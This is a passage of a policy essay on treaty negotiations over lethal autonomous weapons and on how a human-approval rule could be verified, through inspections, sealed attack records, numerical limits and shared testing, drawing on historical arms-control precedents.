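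Britain, France and Germany took positions in between. In September Britain asked for a new mandate that could "command broad support". France said the mandate could be for negotiations, but that it would accept any mandate that could win consensus. Germany had joined France, Belgium and Singapore in a paper that, according to Panama, pointed to Article 8 as another option.

| Proposal | Intended result | Time |
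|---|---|---|
| Seven states | Draft protocol | 25 days in 2027 |
| Peru's ambassador | Draft protocol | 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 |
| France | An instrument, if everyone agrees to negotiate one | Not specified in September |
| Britain | Further work that keeps the September consensus | Not specified in September |
| United States | Voluntary norms | Five years |
| Russia | Continued discussion, with no new restrictions | Not specified in September |
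| Decision of 21 November | An instrument whose legal force is undecided | Two years, 2027 and 2028 |

Supporters of a treaty had just won a vote in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, where 163 countries backed a resolution on 29 October calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations". Nine abstained, and Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. The previous year's resolution, which Stop Killer Robots (2025) quotes, had asked states only to complete the experts' text "with a view to future negotiation". Most governments were now willing to go further, but the General Assembly cannot instruct the CCW.

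Counts of support for a treaty vary because they measure different things. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the figure halfway through the conference. Jurist describes the same 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating a binding instrument, which is weaker. Automated Decision Research counts 130 states that have expressed general support since it began monitoring, and 76 that wanted to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Those 76 endorsed versions written before the last-minute deletions, so some may be less enthusiastic about the text that remains.

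The talks ran into the early hours of Saturday, 21 November. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that some countries objected to the word "negotiate" and states settled on "elaborate". Experts will draft an instrument over the next two years and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

Campaigners called the mandate watered-down. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had said that a mandate for anything less than a protocol would be "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject". That seems too harsh, because states that want a treaty will now have a forum for writing one and a deadline. If the United States or Russia blocks a protocol in 2028, the other states could take the draft to the General Assembly, as states did with the Arms Trade Treaty.

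The opponents also know this, so they have a reason to weaken the draft while they are still part of the negotiations. Governments that want a strong treaty may eventually have to choose between a text that every power accepts and one that would change what the powers do. They should decide before 2028 which clauses they will refuse to give up, or they may face another round of last-minute deletions.

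### What the American and Chinese leaders have said

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), which reported the remark, found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. The evidence for the agreement is therefore one official's description of a private conversation.

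Even if Bessent's description is accurate, the commitment is very broad. People were involved in every strike on Iran, including the one on Minab. An army could also count launching an autonomous weapon as human involvement, even if the weapon then chose its own targets for hours. "Under human control" is a little stronger, but in China's account it applies to AI in general, with no mention of who must control which decision.

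In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi reached a narrower understanding, affirming the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written summaries of the meeting. It is only a political statement, and neither side can inspect the other's launch procedures. It also does not cover the software that warns a president of an incoming attack, which could mislead the person making the decision. But it is clear which decision people must make, so officials on both sides know what they are supposed to do.

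The two governments could do the same for conventional weapons by naming a particular act, such as firing on a crewed ship or aircraft. Axios reported that, after an earlier summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. If a ship's automatic gun shot down the other navy's drone, the governments could use that channel to establish quickly that nobody had ordered an attack.

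A good precedent for such modest arrangements is the agreement on incidents at sea that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, after years of dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. It set rules for how their forces manoeuvred near each other, banned simulated attacks and had officers from the two navies meet every year, but it did not limit weapons. Both sides kept the meetings going through some of the worst years of the Cold War, mainly because neither navy wanted a collision.

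### Why inspecting a drone proves little

Suppose two states agree that a person must approve every attack on people, and one of them lets an inspector examine its drones.

1. The inspector looks at the hardware and finds a camera, a small computer and a radio. A drone that waits for approval needs all of these, and a drone that attacks by itself can have exactly the same parts.
2. The inspector asks to see the software. The state will probably refuse, because an enemy could use it to fool the weapon. Türkiye stated in September that nothing in the experts' report requires states to share source code or training data.
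3. Suppose the state agrees anyway. The inspector may find the instruction that makes the drone wait for approval, but the part that recognises targets is a neural network made up of millions of numbers. Fujimoto and Benz find that methods for interpreting such networks are not yet mature enough to produce evidence that AI experts would generally accept.
4. The inspector tests the drone, and it waits for approval every time. This is good evidence about that version under those conditions. It does not rule out a hidden mode that starts only in a certain area or after a certain date.
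5. The inspector goes home, and a technician installs different software in a few minutes.
6. In the next war, an observer sees the drone dive onto a group of soldiers. Nobody watching from outside can tell whether a person approved the attack.

Nuclear missiles were easier to inspect than drone software is. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, and Fujimoto and Benz describe the two as externally identical. The missiles carried different warheads, so experts built a detector that could tell them apart by the neutrons they gave off. Replacing a missile's warheads takes equipment and time, and may leave signs that a satellite can photograph, whereas an army can change the software on thousands of drones at once, indoors.

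Inspectors can catch some violations by examining a weapon's hardware, but hardware alone cannot confirm that a state is complying. The Molniya drones in Zaporizhzhia reportedly had no antennas, so nobody could have approved the final target or stopped them. If a drone does have an antenna, that shows only that someone could have intervened.

### Sealed records of each attack

Since inspecting the weapon beforehand proves little, a treaty could require evidence of what happened in each attack. The army would record the sensor data, the operator's actions and the software version. On the same day, it would use a mathematical function to turn the record into a short code and give the code to an international body. The code would not reveal where the attack took place or how the weapon worked. If the army later changed even a single pixel of video in the record, the function would produce a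 different code, and an inspector comparing the record with the original code would notice.

Inspectors would not have to open every record. Suppose they choose 50 at random each year. The chance that they find at least one attack without human approval is:

1 − (1 − share of attacks without approval × chance that the record reveals it)⁵⁰

| Attacks without approval | If the record always reveals it | If it does so half the time |
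|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 22% |
| 5% | 92% | 72% |
| 10% | 99% | 92% |

A state that broke the rule regularly would probably be caught, but one that broke it rarely might go undetected for years. In the arms-race game, cheating stopped being worthwhile once discovery was more likely than not, but in that model cheats were discovered before they gained anything. An annual audit would come after the state had gained from cheating, and perhaps after the war had ended.

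The calculation also assumes that every attack has a record, but an army could leave its autonomous attacks out of the system. Comparing the number of records with the number of strikes that satellites and journalists observe would expose large omissions but not small ones. Many drones destroy themselves when they strike, so the record would have to come from the operator's equipment, and it would stop when the radio link failed. An army could also fabricate an approval before sealing the file, and even a genuine approval doesn't show that the operator had time to think.

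Such a system became harder to propose when the term "traceability" was deleted from the experts' report. Russia, India and Israel had complained that terms like it were unclear. In response, a delegate from the University of Nottingham defined traceability as recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. An auditor would need those records. A group of allies could still adopt the definition among themselves and test whether sealed records work.

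### Inspection after incidents

Inspectors could instead wait until an attack appears to have broken the rules, then examine the wreckage and records and question the people involved. They would know what they were looking for, and the state would not have to reveal every weapon it owned. Ukrainian experts learned a good deal about the Molniya drones this way.

But an army that expected such inspections would encrypt its weapons' code or have their computers erase themselves. A neutral team would need access to both the wreckage, which the victim usually holds, and the attacker's records. The victim has a reason to blame the other side, and the attacker has a reason to withhold its records. Since 1997, the Chemical Weapons Convention has let any member demand a short-notice inspection of another, but none has done so, partly because a false accusation would be embarrassing and could invite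 one in return.

This method would also miss violations that look like ordinary attacks. If a drone selects and kills a soldier without human approval, no one may think to investigate, because soldiers are often killed in battle. Inspectors would hear mostly about dead civilians, who already have the most legal protection. A ban on machines that select people as targets, which is meant to protect soldiers as well, would be the hardest rule to enforce.

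### Limits on visible features and numbers

States could avoid the software problem by setting limits on things that inspectors can see or count. They might agree that no armed drone may exceed a certain range or stay in the air for more than an hour, or that each navy may have only a certain number of armed unmanned ships. New START, the treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, worked roughly like this. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and let inspectors check the missiles and bombers that carried them.

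States can realistically count each other's large, expensive machines. Satellites can photograph an unmanned warship in a shipyard, for example. Counting small attack drones like Ukraine's is hopeless, because a workshop can assemble them from civilian parts.

Such limits are also imprecise. A ban on long-range drones would remove many that people control carefully but allow a short-range drone to hunt people by itself. Generals would object more to the first effect. Still, a limit on flying time reduces how long a weapon can search without a new human decision, whatever software it carries, and inspectors could check compliance by weighing the battery or fuel tank.

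### Shared testing standards

Rival states can also agree on how to test weapons without agreeing to limit them. Fujimoto and Benz recommend confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation rather than agreed reductions. The voluntary exchanges the United States proposed in September would be one such measure, and India also wanted to use the talks to compare national practice.

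A common test could settle some arguments that states have not resolved in general terms. In September, Türkiye said it was unrealistic to demand absolute predictability from systems that learn, and Pakistan replied that it was not demanding that. They could instead agree on how often a weapon may mistake a surrendering soldier for a target, and on the images and weather conditions used to test this. Each state would test its own weapons and publish the results but not the software.

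International testing would help most with dangers that both sides want to avoid, such as shooting down an airliner. It would do very little against a state that wanted to cheat, because that state could test one version of a weapon and field another. It might also help a state sell a dangerous weapon, because the manufacturer could advertise that the weapon had passed. Allies who operate together have better reasons to report honestly, since their own troops are in danger if a partner's weapon fails.

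### Whether an unverifiable limit is worthless

Combining these methods would make frequent, large-scale violations risky, but a careful state could still hide a few. Many officials conclude that a limit nobody can verify restrains only honest states. The history of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, is good evidence for this view. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people, deceiving Western governments that had destroyed their own weapons. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

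Other unverified limits have worked better. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of poison gas and had no inspectors either. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Japan used it in China, against enemies who could not retaliate with gas. But Britain and Germany, which both held large stocks, did not use it against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War. Fear of retaliation was probably the main reason, though the ban helped by making clear which act would provoke it. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers also has no inspection system, but no army is known to have made them a regular weapon.

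States may break a limit even when others can see them do it. In the 1930s the main naval powers agreed that submarines must not sink merchant ships before putting the people on board in a place of safety. Violations were easy to see, but Germany abandoned the rule early in the Second World War, and the United States ordered unrestricted attacks on Japanese shipping within hours of Pearl Harbor, because following the rule would have made submarines nearly useless against armed convoys. The INF Treaty had some of the most intrusive inspections ever agreed, but they ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of deploying a forbidden missile, which Russia denied, and the treaty collapsed in 2019.

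In these cases, how much a state stood to gain by cheating seems to have mattered at least as much as whether others could catch it. Some limits on autonomous weapons are therefore much more promising than others. Hardly any government wants a machine to decide on a nuclear launch, so a promise not to allow it could hold without inspectors. An army loses fairly little if people approve each attack near the front, where fibre-optic cables keep operators connected to their drones. A ban on drones that choose vehicles far behind enemy lines would be much harder to maintain, because jamming can leave an army with no other way to find moving targets there.

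A limit can also restrain the state that accepts it, whatever its rivals do. If a treaty forbids autonomous attacks on people, engineers can refuse to build that capability, officers can refuse an order to use it, and courts can punish a minister who hides it. These checks are much weaker in a dictatorship, so a democracy that signs takes a military risk if its rival is secretly preparing to cheat.

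A member state can reduce the risk from other members' violations without breaking the agreement itself. It can invest in jamming, decoys and air defences that work against both autonomous and piloted drones, and keep studying how autonomous drones behave. The treaty can also let members withdraw at short notice after a proven violation. This makes joining safer, but members may withdraw before anyone has attacked them, as five countries did from the landmine treaty.
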